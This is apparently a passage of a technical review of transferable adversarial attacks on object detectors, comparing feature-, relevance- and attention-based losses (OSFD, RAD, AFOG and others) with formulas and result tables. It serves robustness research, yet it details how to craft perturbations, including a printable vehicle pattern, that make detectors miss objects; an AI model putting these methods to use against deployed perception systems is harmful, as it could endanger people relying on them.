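An attack loss can also use the feature maps that a surrogate computes before its head outputs scores or boxes. Most such attacks use feature maps from the backbone, because detectors share backbones much more often than heads. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) explains that researchers generally design backbones separately from the detection-specific parts, so one backbone can serve many detectors. Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DETR have very different heads, but all three often use a ResNet, a convolutional network first developed for classifying images. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) tested three surrogates against nine detectors and found that the surrogates with ResNet backbones could attack most of the detectors. *Multi-Task Consistency-based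 Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also concludes that the backbone is more important for transfer.

Suppose a backbone computes two features for a dog, each with a value of 4. The surrogate's head uses the first feature as its score for "dog", and the target detector's head uses the second. An output-based attack lowers the first feature to 0, which hides the dog from the surrogate but leaves the target detector's score at 4. An attack that lowers both features to 2 reduces the surrogate's score by less, but it also halves the target detector's score. The direction of the change also matters, because raising both features to 8 would change them more but make both detectors more confident.

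The example assumes that the two detectors compute the same features. Real detectors with the same type of backbone may start from the same ImageNet-pretrained parameters, but their parameters differ after training.

### UEA

Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, noticed that Faster R-CNN and SSD300 both used the VGG16 backbone. Their attack, UEA (Unified and Efficient Adversary), adds a feature loss to DAG's class loss. UEA minimises

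$$L_{\text{fea}}=\sum_{m}\big\|A_m\circ\big(F_m(x+\delta)-R_m\big)\big\|_2$$

where $F_m$ is the feature map at layer $m$, $R_m$ is a fixed map of random numbers, and $\circ$ multiplies the maps position by position. The loss pulls the features of every image towards the same meaningless pattern. The weights $A_m$ concentrate the attack on objects. For each pixel, UEA adds up the objectness scores of the proposals that cover it and divides by the total number of proposals, which is 300. If 60 proposals with a score of 0.9 cover a pixel on a car, its weight is 0.18. A background pixel under three proposals with a score of 0.1 has a weight of only 0.001.

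UEA trains a generator, a second network that produces the altered image in a single pass, instead of optimising a perturbation for each image. This takes 0.01 seconds, compared with 9.3 for DAG. On PASCAL VOC, both attacks lowered the mAP of the surrogate, Faster R-CNN, from 0.70 to 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1). On SSD300, DAG lowered mAP only from 0.68 to 0.64, but UEA lowered it to 0.20.

SSD's lack of proposals, which Wei and colleagues blame for DAG's failure, can't be the main obstacle, since Zhang and Wang successfully ran DAG directly on SSD. A better argument for the feature loss is that a generator Wei and colleagues trained with the class loss alone still worked on Faster R-CNN but had a limited effect on SSD300. However, UEA penalises large perturbations instead of capping them, so adding a second attack loss may also have led the generator to make larger changes.

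### Maximising the distance between features

A simpler approach is to push the features as far as possible from their original values, without specifying where they should go. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, proposed NRDM (neural representation distortion method), which maximises

$$L_{\text{NRDM}}=\big\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\big\|_2^2$$

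at a middle layer of VGG16. The loss needs no labels or boxes, so an attacker can compute it on an image classifier and test the result on a detector. Naseer and colleagues did so with RetinaNet, a one-stage detector.

At the start of the attack, $\delta=0$ and the two feature maps are identical. The loss is then at its minimum, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for the first step. NRDM avoids this by adding random noise to the image, and the noise also influences whether a given feature ends up rising or falling.

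Naseer and colleagues based NRDM partly on a measurement of how much attacks distort a network's features. As the basic multi-step attack took more steps, it transferred less well and distorted the features less. With momentum, which Dong and colleagues had studied, the distortion stayed high. This shows only a correlation between distortion and transfer, because momentum also changes other properties of the perturbation.

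Li, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *TransRPN*, used a similar loss on region proposal networks. Several of them had worked on RAP, which attacks the outputs of these networks. TransRPN instead minimises the average cosine similarity between the original and altered feature maps at three layers:

$$L_{\text{TransRPN}}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{F_i(x)\cdot F_i(x+\delta)}{\|F_i(x)\|\,\|F_i(x+\delta)\|}$$

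Cosine similarity depends on the pattern of the features, not their overall size. Doubling every feature value leaves the similarity to the original features at 1, so strengthening all the features equally does not improve this loss. The published algorithm also starts from the unaltered image ($\delta=0$), where the gradient of the loss is zero. In practice, rounding errors presumably leave a tiny gradient, which the sign function turns into a full-size step.

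Li, Chang and colleagues compared several losses on a region proposal network with a VGG16 backbone, using 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 15. The table gives the mAP of four COCO detectors at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Attack loss | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | SSD, VGG16 | YOLOv3, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Objectness | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
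| Box shape | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Features | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Features and objectness | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

All the losses worked on the detector with the same backbone and type of head, but only the attacks that used the feature loss transferred well to the other detectors. Adding the objectness loss to the feature loss made transfer worse. Li, Chang and colleagues suggest that the extra term draws part of the gradient away from the features. Their objectness loss is the logarithm of the objectness score, which saturates, so a better output-based loss might have narrowed the gap.

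TransRPN lowered the mAP of SSD300, which UEA also attacked, from 0.68 to 0.26 without a generator or a class loss. A feature loss alone can thus achieve most of what UEA did.

Sharing a backbone with the surrogate did not consistently make a detector more vulnerable, though. When the surrogate had a ResNet-50 backbone, the attack lowered SSD with ResNet-50 only from 0.42 to 0.31, but it lowered Faster R-CNN with VGG16 from 0.47 to 0.06. The head seems to have mattered more than the backbone here, or perhaps the image size did, since SSD normally shrinks its input. VGG16 was also a better surrogate than the three ResNets. Naseer and colleagues had likewise reported that Inception and ResNet did not allow enough distortion for their attack.

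Moving the loss to the features doesn't guarantee better transfer either. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (2022) compared an attack on the features of Faster R-CNN's ResNet-50 backbone with two attacks on its box loss that used input transformations. The feature attack left ATSS, a one-stage detector, with an mAP of 0.51, compared with 0.48 and 0.39 for the box attacks. The ranking was the same on FCOS, with mAPs of 0.51, 0.48 and 0.42.

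### FDA

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, reconstructed images from a classifier's features to see how output-based attacks affect those features. After a standard multi-step attack on the class scores, the reconstruction still closely resembled the original photograph, even though the classifier gave the wrong label. Another network component that used the same features might therefore still recognise the object.

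Their attack, FDA (Feature Disruptive Attack), specifies which features should fall and which should rise. At each position of a feature map, it computes the mean of the original values across all channels (the different features that the layer computes there). FDA then lowers the features that were above the mean and raises those that were below it. For each layer, it maximises

$$\log\big\|F_{\text{below}}(x+\delta)\big\|_2-\log\big\|F_{\text{above}}(x+\delta)\big\|_2$$

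where the two vectors contain all the features of the layer that started below or above the mean at their position. If a position has four features with values of 8, 2, 1 and 1, the mean is 3, so FDA suppresses the first and amplifies the rest. The assumption is that large values support the current prediction and small ones do not. Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation.

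With a perturbation budget of 8, FDA moved the last features before ResNet-152's classification layer by an average cosine distance of 0.81, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for three output-based attacks. The difference was much smaller on Inception-v3, at 0.55 compared with 0.41 to 0.51. FDA is designed to disrupt features, so its larger effect on them is unsurprising. More informatively, it also damaged image captioning and style transfer, tasks that reuse a classifier's features, without access to the networks that perform them.

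FDA was designed for classifiers, and its rule does not distinguish between objects and background. It also has trouble with features that can be negative, because the L2 norm ignores sign. Increasing the norm of a group of negative values can make them more negative instead of raising them.

Later attacks on classifiers use the network's output to decide which features to change. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) describes several, including FIA and NAA. FIA weights each feature by an average gradient, while NAA estimates each feature's contribution to the output by integrating along a path between two inputs. Both then suppress the most important features. The weights again depend on the surrogate's final layers, so these attacks are a compromise between feature-based and output-based losses.

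### OSFD

In 2024, Ding, Chen and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, proposed OSFD, a feature loss designed for detectors. A detector has to locate objects as well as recognise them, and its backbone tends to produce high values at the positions where the objects are. OSFD tries to suppress these values and amplify weaker ones nearby, so that other detectors confuse the object with its surroundings. It maximises

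$$L_{\text{OSFD}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\big(F_{ij}(T(x+\delta))-k\,F_{ij}(x)\big)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of backbone stages, $N_i$ is the number of values in the feature map of stage $i$, and $T$ is a random transformation that rotates, resizes and blurs the altered image. The clean image is not transformed. The constant $k$, which Ding and colleagues set to 3, multiplies the clean image's features.

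Leaving out the constant $1/N_i$, the gradient of the loss with respect to one feature of the altered image is

$$2\,(F_{\text{adv}}-k\,F_{\text{clean}})$$

A negative gradient means that the attack lowers the feature, and a positive one that it raises it. Four cases show what the transformation and $k$ contribute:

| Case | $F_{\text{adv}}$ | $F_{\text{clean}}$ | $k$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
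| On the object | 10 | 10 | 3 | −40 |
| Beside the object, after a rotation | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | +5 |
| Beside the object, no transformation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | −2 |
| On the object, no transformation | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

On the object, the feature starts at 10 and the loss compares it with 30. The quickest way to increase the difference is to lower the feature, so the attack suppresses it. In the second case, the rotation has moved part of the object, with a feature value of 4, to a position where the clean image has only 0.5. The loss compares the 4 with 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and because 4 is larger, the attack amplifies the feature.

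Without a transformation, every feature starts at its clean value $f$, so with $k=3$ the initial gradient is $2(f-3f)=-4f$. This suppresses all positive features, including the weak ones beside the object. With $k=1$, the initial gradient is zero everywhere. This happens in NRDM, which Ding and colleagues describe as OSFD with $k=1$.

The same formula handles negative features better than FDA does. A feature of −10 has a gradient of +40, so the attack moves it towards zero, just as it does with a feature of +10. If the layer allows both signs, the attack can then reverse its sign.

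Ding and colleagues explain the amplification only for the first step. Each later step draws a new transformation, which changes the gradient for the same feature. If the part with a value of 4 stays where it was, the loss compares it with 12 and the gradient is −16. If a rotation moves it onto the centre of the object, the loss compares it with 30 and the gradient is −52. Momentum averages these effects, and in this example the net result would usually be suppression. Amplification is more likely where the clean features are close to zero, because even a small value there exceeds $k$ times the clean one, and the gradient grows as the value rises.

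The transformations depend on the positions and sizes of the labelled objects, although the loss uses no labels. OSFD rotates the image by up to 7 degrees around a point near the centre of an object or of the whole image. At 7 degrees, a pixel 300 pixels from that point moves by about 37 pixels, or a little over two positions on a feature map with a stride of 16. For resizing, OSFD picks an object at random and enlarges the image by up to a limit that depends on the object's size. In an image 800 pixels high, the limit is 5% for an object 50 pixels tall and 10% for any object taller than 100 pixels.

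### OSFD's transfer between eight detectors

Ding and colleagues tested OSFD on 2,000 PASCAL VOC images with a perturbation budget of 5 out of 255 and 200 steps per attack. They used eight detectors trained on COCO, four of which also served as surrogates. All the competing attacks used momentum and the random resizing and padding described earlier. Ding and colleagues also ran OSFD's loss with this standard transformation in place of its own. The table gives the average mAP of the seven detectors other than the surrogate, with each surrogate's backbone in brackets:

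| Attack | YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | VFNet (ResNet-50) | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | Mask R-CNN (Swin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.636 | 0.616 | 0.622 | 0.617 |
| TOG | 0.373 | 0.215 | 0.130 | 0.123 |
| NRDM | 0.272 | 0.138 | 0.147 | 0.123 |
| FDA | 0.329 | 0.079 | 0.083 | 0.437 |
| NAA | 0.316 | 0.133 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| OSFD, standard transformation | 0.150 | 0.051 | 0.058 | 0.085 |
| OSFD, own transformations | 0.118 | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.054 |

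OSFD transferred best from every surrogate, but the ranking of the other attacks depended on the surrogate. FDA ranked second when the surrogate was VFNet or Faster R-CNN, and last by a wide margin when it was Mask R-CNN. Ding and colleagues attribute FDA's poor results on YOLOv3 to negative feature values. The same problem may explain its poor results with Mask R-CNN, whose Swin backbone can also produce negative features.

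Ding and colleagues conclude that attacking features generally transfers better than attacking the training loss, as TOG does, but their results only partly support this. NRDM, which attacks features, transferred better than TOG when the attacks were made on YOLOv3 or VFNet, equally well on Mask R-CNN, and worse on Faster R-CNN. TOG is also not the strongest output-based attack. Li, Xu and colleagues found that DAG and LGP both transferred better than TOG from Faster R-CNN, and Ding and colleagues tested neither.

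The results vary widely between target detectors. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, OSFD lowered the mAP of the four targets with ResNet-50 backbones to between 0.001 and 0.004. The mAP was higher for YOLOv3 (0.049), Mask R-CNN (0.077) and YOLOX (0.144), which has a different convolutional backbone, CSPDarknet. Because more than half of the targets have a ResNet backbone, the average of 0.039 partly reflects which detectors Ding and colleagues chose.

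DETR, one of the four detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone, saw its mAP fall from 0.623 to 0.004. The attack therefore transferred to a detector with a transformer encoder and decoder, but not to a transformer backbone. Mask R-CNN, the only detector tested with such a backbone, was less affected than DETR. Winter and colleagues included OSFD in their 2026 benchmark.

In Ding and colleagues' examples, the surrogate no longer detects the original objects but outputs many false boxes on and around them. It often splits a large object into several smaller detections. Other detectors also miss the objects but do not always produce the false boxes. OSFD thus combines vanishing with fabrication, and the vanishing seems to transfer more reliably.

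### How much of the gain comes from the loss

Testing OSFD's loss with the standard transformation helps separate the loss's effect from that of OSFD's transformations. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, replacing TOG's loss with OSFD's lowers the average mAP from 0.130 to 0.058, and then replacing the standard transformation with OSFD's lowers it to 0.039. By this measure, the loss accounts for about four fifths of OSFD's advantage over TOG.

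The value of $k$ appears to matter most. NRDM, which is roughly the same loss with $k=1$, reaches only 0.147 with the same transformation. OSFD's loss also does better than NRDM's with the other three surrogates, although the gap is smaller with Mask R-CNN (0.085 compared with 0.123).

But OSFD's loss works poorly without transformations. When Ding and colleagues removed them and kept only the loss and momentum, the average rose from 0.039 to 0.195, worse than all the competing attacks from Faster R-CNN. This comparison is unfair to OSFD because the other attacks kept their transformations, and Ding and colleagues do not report how TOG or FDA perform without theirs. Still, one can't credit the loss with a fixed share of the gain, because the transformation determines which features the loss amplifies.

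The target detectors did not all benefit equally from the transformations:

| Target detector | Backbone | With transformations | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 0.001 | 0.029 |
| VFNet | ResNet-50 | 0.001 | 0.046 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 0.004 | 0.055 |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 0.049 | 0.302 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin | 0.077 | 0.403 |
| YOLOX | CSPDarknet | 0.144 | 0.501 |

Even without transformations, the attack destroyed most of the accuracy of the detectors with ResNet backbones, but less than half that of the others. The loss and momentum were thus enough for transfer between similar backbones, while transfer between different ones depended mostly on the transformations. Rotation helped more than resizing or blurring. Removing it raised the average to 0.062, compared with 0.048 without resizing and 0.046 without blurring.

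TransRPN gave the opposite result. Random resizing and padding made its feature loss transfer less well and raised the mAP of Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 from 0.02 to 0.11. Li, Chang and colleagues suspect that the technique suits classifiers better than detectors, but the number of steps may be a better explanation. TransRPN took 20 steps that each changed a pixel value by 1, with a budget of 15, so a pixel could use the whole budget only if nearly all its steps went in the same direction. Random transformations make the steps' directions less consistent. They also weakened the attack on the detector with the surrogate's own backbone, which suggests that the attack had not converged. OSFD takes 200 steps, so the randomness has much more chance to average out.

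The missing experiment would combine an output-based loss, such as TOG's, with OSFD's transformations. If the transformations improved TOG as much as they improve OSFD, the case for attacking features would be weaker. A fuller test would combine each loss with each transformation and report results separately for targets with backbones similar to the surrogate's and targets with different ones.

### NumbOD and AugTrans

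Two later attacks again compute their losses on the detector's outputs. *NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes using the features output by the detector, but these are its final boxes and class scores. The attack selects the boxes that best match each real object, pushes their corners towards the top-left corner of the image and raises their score for "background". Another loss term increases changes to the image's fine detail and limits changes to its coarse structure. This term depends only on the image, so its gradient is the same for every detector.

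NumbOD lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO from 0.510 to 0.004 and Deformable DETR's from 0.608 to 0.017. Zhou and colleagues computed each perturbation on the same detector they tested it on, so these results do not measure transfer. The loss term for fine detail could help with transfer if different detectors rely on similar textures, but they did not test this.

*AugTrans* (Pandey, Mi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing experiment. Its loss is a weighted sum of Faster R-CNN's training losses, with extra weight on objectness. At each step, the attack averages the gradient over ten copies of the image, transformed by rotations around objects, resizing that depends on object size, and random noise. With a ResNet-50 backbone and the same budget as OSFD, it lowered the COCO score of YOLOv5s, a small one-stage detector, from 0.326 to 0.021. DETR's score fell from 0.425 to 0.028,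 compared with 0.099 under an earlier attack, and DINO's fell to 0.054, compared with 0.151. An output-based loss can therefore transfer well when the transformations are strong enough. As in OSFD's test, DETR and DINO had the same type of backbone as the surrogate, but YOLOv5s did not.

Output terms that hurt transfer in TransRPN helped it in experiments by Pandey and colleagues. Removing the objectness loss raised the mAP of YOLOv5s on PASCAL VOC, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, from 0.180 to 0.384. Removing the classification loss raised it to 0.243. YOLOv5s also outputs objectness scores, which may be why the objectness loss transferred so well to it.

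It is harder to tell how much the transformations contributed, because the published figures conflict. In one experiment on COCO, an attack with only generic transformations reduced YOLOv5s's score to 0.132, and the complete set of object-aware transformations reduced it to 0.021. In another, the generic attack with object-aware resizing added reduced the score only to 0.295, a much weaker result than the 0.132 from the generic attack alone in the first experiment.

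## Losses computed on attention and relevance maps

Some attacks compute their loss on relevance maps or attention maps to try to change which parts of an image a detector relies on. Every detector has to use a dog's pixels to find the dog, so an attack that makes one detector rely less on those pixels might have the same effect on others.

In many papers, "attention" refers to both relevance maps and self-attention. A relevance map estimates how much each pixel contributed to a particular output, such as the "dog" score of one box. Researchers compute it afterwards to explain the output, and the detector does not use it. Self-attention is a step in a transformer's computation. It gives each position in the feature map a set of weights that determine how much information that position takes from every other position, so changing these weights changes the detector's output.

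### Relevance Attack on Detectors

*Relevance Attack on Detectors* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) reports that three detectors with different architectures had similar relevance maps for the same stop sign. Its attack, RAD, suppresses the surrogate's relevance map. This is meant to change the maps of other detectors too.

RAD computes the map with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and divides a score among the pixels. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that feed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions:

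$$R_n^{(l)}=\sum_m\frac{a_n w^+_{nm}}{\sum_{n'}a_{n'}w^+_{n'm}}\,R_m^{(l+1)}$$

Here $a_n$ is the value of unit $n$, and $w^+_{nm}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $m$, with negative weights set to zero. For example, if two units contribute 2 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 6, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. RAD uses a related rule for units whose values can be negative.

On a classifier, the method explains one class at a time. A detector has many outputs, so Chen and colleagues start from a set $T$ of $m$ class scores, which belong to the 20 most confident boxes. If $y_n$ is the probability for output $n$, the starting relevance is

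$$R_n^{(L)}=\begin{cases}y_n(1-y_n) & n\in T\\[2pt] -\frac{1}{m}\,y_n\sum_{t\in T}y_t & n\notin T\end{cases}$$

A box with probability 0.5 starts with relevance 0.25, while one with probability 0.99 starts with only 0.01. The map therefore gives little weight to the most confident detections, much as saturated output-based losses do.

RAD's loss is the relevance map itself, $h(x,T)$. The map has one value per pixel, so the attack has to reduce it to a single number before computing a gradient. In the propagation rule, the fractions that divide each unit's relevance add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance. If RAD sums the map, the total therefore equals the sum of the starting values, which depends only on the output scores. RAD would then be an output-based attack with unusual weights, and the location of the relevance in the image would not affect the loss. Normalising the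 map or summing absolute values would break this equality.

Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on YOLOv3 in 10 steps with a budget of 16. At each step, RAD averages the gradient over four copies of the image, each darker than the last. The table gives the COCO mAP of eight other detectors. The "noise" column shows the effect of resizing the images and adding random noise.

| Target detector | No attack | Noise | DAG | RAD, no darker copies | RAD |
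|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 18.1 | 14.6 |
| RetinaNet | 38.1 | 31.2 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 42.1 | 35.0 | 26.8 | 24.3 | 20.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 42.5 | 34.3 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 19.1 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 45.7 | 37.5 | 28.9 | 26.4 | 22.3 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 46.9 | 38.8 | 31.0 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| EfficientDet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 40.6 | 39.9 | 35.0 |
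| Average | 42.4 | 35.2 | 27.5 | 25.0 | 21.1 |

Six of the eight detectors lost more than half their mAP, although the paper's abstract reports this for all eight. EfficientDet lost only about a third.

Chen and colleagues gave DAG the same update rule as RAD, and the published formula for this rule includes the darker copies. RAD's lead of 6.4 points over DAG should therefore come from its loss or from its choice of boxes, as it attacked only 20 while DAG attacked 3,000. Separating these two effects would require running both losses on the same boxes.

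The choice of surrogate affected the results more than it should have if relevance maps were a common property of detectors. Perturbations computed on YOLOv3 left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 17.0, compared with 25.7 for those computed on RetinaNet and 26.5 for those computed on Mask R-CNN. But RetinaNet was a better surrogate than YOLOv3 for attacking instance segmentation, which outlines each object. Perturbations computed on RetinaNet lowered Cascade Mask R-CNN's segmentation score to 11.9, while those computed on YOLOv3 lowered it only to 18.6. The two rankings are hard to reconcile, because Cascade Mask R-CNN draws its outlines inside the boxes it finds.

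### Why relevance maps look alike

Relevance maps may look alike because of how researchers compute them. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed that the propagation rule above loses information about the output as it works back to the pixels. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and long products of such matrices tend to produce the same pattern whatever relevance they start from.

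Suppose a network has two units per layer. The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. Two maps that start as (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) after one layer, and (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48) after two. After five layers, their corresponding entries differ by about 0.002.

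Sixt and colleagues found that relevance maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical for the classifier VGG16. Replacing the parameters of the later layers with random numbers also hardly changed the maps. Such a map mostly reflects the image and the early layers. Chen and colleagues argue that RAD transfers because relevance maps don't depend on the model, but such a map would hardly depend on the detections either.

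It is unclear how far this applies to RAD, whose starting values include negative relevance. Sixt and colleagues tested a similar method that subtracts one map from another, but it did not solve the problem. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) partially defends these rules, arguing that they align the map with the input by filtering out negative contributions. The map still captures information that matters for the decision, on this account, even though it is insensitive to random parameters.

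Networks that give identical outputs can have very different relevance maps. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a change to a VGG19 classifier that leaves its outputs the same but moves nearly all the relevance to image regions with no connection to the output being explained.

Chen and colleagues show that relevance maps lose their structure under attack, but this does not establish that RAD's perturbations transfer because they disrupt the maps. The map is computed from the output scores, so any attack that changes the scores can change the map. A better test would compute RAD on a surrogate whose last layers have random parameters. If the perturbations transferred as well as before, RAD would be disrupting early features, and the map would be only a convenient way to get a gradient.

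### The separable-attention loss

*Transferable Physical Attack against Object Detection with Separable Attention* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) treats the object and its background separately. The attack optimises a visible pattern on a simulated vehicle, so its results are not comparable with those of attacks limited to small perturbations.

Their maps follow Grad-CAM, a method that explains an output using the feature map of a chosen layer instead of tracing relevance back to the pixels. For a layer with channels $F^k$ and $Z$ positions, the map is

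$$S=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_kF^k\Big),\qquad w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial F^k_{ij}}$$

where $y$ is the highest combined objectness and class score, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The map is high where a channel that supports the detection has high values. Because Grad-CAM uses ordinary gradients, it does not have the problem that Sixt and colleagues found.

Zhang and colleagues average the maps over several transformed copies of the image and add up the maps from several layers. Let $\bar S_f$ and $\bar S_b$ be the mean values on the foreground (the vehicle) and the background, and let $\bar S^{\text{top}}$ be the mean of the 100 highest values in each region. The attack minimises

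$$\alpha_1\big(\bar S_f-\bar S_b\big)+\alpha_2\left(\frac{\bar S_f^{\text{top}}}{\bar S_f}-\frac{\bar S_b^{\text{top}}}{\bar S_b}\right)$$

together with terms that keep the pattern smooth and printable. The part with $\alpha_1$ lowers the map on the vehicle and raises it elsewhere. The part with $\alpha_2$ flattens peaks on the vehicle and sharpens them in the background. Halving every value on the vehicle would leave its ratio unchanged, so this part depends only on how the values are distributed. The pattern covers only the vehicle, so the attack can raise the background's values only indirectly, through layers that combine information from both regions.

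With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, Zhang and colleagues also ran the foreground and background terms separately. The table gives the average precision of six target detectors, all of them fine-tuned on images from the same simulator:

| Target detector | No attack | Foreground only | Background only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 89.1 | 28.2 | 70.7 | 20.6 |
| Mask R-CNN | 92.5 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 33.8 |
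| RetinaNet | 90.1 | 50.9 | 77.3 | 44.9 |
| SSD | 84.3 | 26.6 | 20.8 | 28.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 85.1 | 69.1 | 77.1 | 70.7 |
| Deformable DETR | 90.3 | 68.9 | 68.1 | 68.0 |

On the first three detectors, the foreground term accounts for most of the attack's effect, and the background term adds a little. On SSD, the background term works better alone than combined with the foreground term. On Deformable DETR, either term alone works about as well as both together. If these detectors distributed attention in the same way, the terms would probably rank more consistently across them.

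Attacking an attention map does not guarantee good transfer either. Zhang and colleagues compared their separable-attention loss with the losses of three earlier attacks, two of which, DAS and ATA, also act on attention maps. With YOLOv5 as the surrogate, ATA left Faster R-CNN with an average precision of 77.0. FCA, which has a simpler loss, lowered it to 38.1, and the separable-attention loss lowered it to 31.7. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, FCA transferred better to RetinaNet, lowering its average precision to 32.7, compared with 40.9 for the separable-attention loss.

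Averaging the maps over three sets of random transformations raised the attack success rate by about 20 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to averaging removing noise specific to the surrogate. But random transformations also improve transfer for losses that don't use maps. A suitable control would minimise the score $y$ directly over the same transformed copies, and only the improvement over this control could be attributed to the map.

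### AFOG

The "attention map" in AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient) is a set of weights, one per pixel value, that the attack learns along with the perturbation. It is not a relevance map or self-attention. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues designed it on the assumption that some parts of an image are more vulnerable than others, and not necessarily the parts a person would expect (*Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, 2025).

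AFOG multiplies a perturbation $P$ by the weight map $A$ and updates both at every step:

$$x_k=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x+A_k\odot P_k\big)$$

$$A_{k+1}=A_k+\alpha_A\,\mathrm{norm}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_k}\right),\qquad P_{k+1}=P_k+\alpha_P\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial P_k}\right)$$

The map starts at 1 everywhere, and the perturbation starts as random noise within the budget. The function "norm" rescales the gradient. The loss is output-based:

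$$L=\sum_i\big[f(x,b_i)-f(x_k,b'_i)\big]+\sum_i\big[f(x,c_i)-f(x_k,c'_i)\big]$$

The loss compares the detector's confidence in its boxes $b_i$ and classes $c_i$ on the original and altered images. The published pseudocode subtracts the two update steps, but the text describes maximising the loss, so adding them is probably correct.

The equations show what the map measures. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered image. Ignoring the projection, the chain rule gives

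$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=g\odot P,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial P}=g\odot A$$

If a pixel's perturbation is +4 and its gradient is positive, the perturbation helps the attack and the pixel's weight rises. With the same gradient, a perturbation of −4 works against the attack and the weight falls. The map's values therefore grow where the perturbation has repeatedly had the same sign as the gradient, much as momentum builds up. They do not measure which parts of the image the detector relies on. Positive weights do not change the sign of the gradient for $P$, so they affect the direction of its steps only through later gradients.

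Yahn and colleagues attacked twelve detectors on COCO, using 10 steps and a budget of 8 out of 255. They also tested a vanishing version, which replaces the original predictions with an empty list, and a fabrication version, which treats even the least confident predictions as real objects. The table gives the mAP:

| Detector and backbone | No attack | AFOG | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
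| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Deformable DETR, ResNet-50 | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| AlignDETR, ResNet-50 | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DINO, ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
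| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA, Swin-L | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The general attack was weakest on AlignDETR and DETA, both of which change how DETR's training pairs predictions with objects. The vanishing version worked well on both, so the choice of labels probably caused the weakness.

The weight map accounts for only a small part of these results. It improved the attack by 15.1% on average, with the largest improvement, 30.6%, on InternImage. If these figures are relative reductions in mAP, an attack without the map would still have lowered InternImage from 56.9 to about 10.5. The map also does little to confine the perturbation, which changes about 97% of pixels on average. On convolutional detectors, AFOG performed about as well as TOG, which has no such map. TOG was stronger on YOLOv3, and AFOG was slightly stronger on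 SSD300 and Faster R-CNN.

All of these are white-box results. Yahn and colleagues report that AFOG improved on the next best attack on a Swin detector by 82.7%, but AFOG had full access to the detector, while the other attack's perturbations came from a surrogate. In the same comparison, RAD's transferred perturbations left DETR with an mAP of 27.2 and the Swin detector with 47.2, compared with 28.6 and 50.7 for DAG, which does not use relevance. Relevance maps therefore gave only a small advantage against these detectors.

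AFOG's map usually concentrates on the main objects in early steps, then spreads to their surroundings. In a photograph of a boat, it spread to the sky. DETR's encoder lets every position influence every other, so a perturbation in the sky can affect the boat's features. The general attack also tends to produce false detections, and empty areas have room for them. The map could therefore spread to the sky even if DETR does not use the sky to recognise boats.

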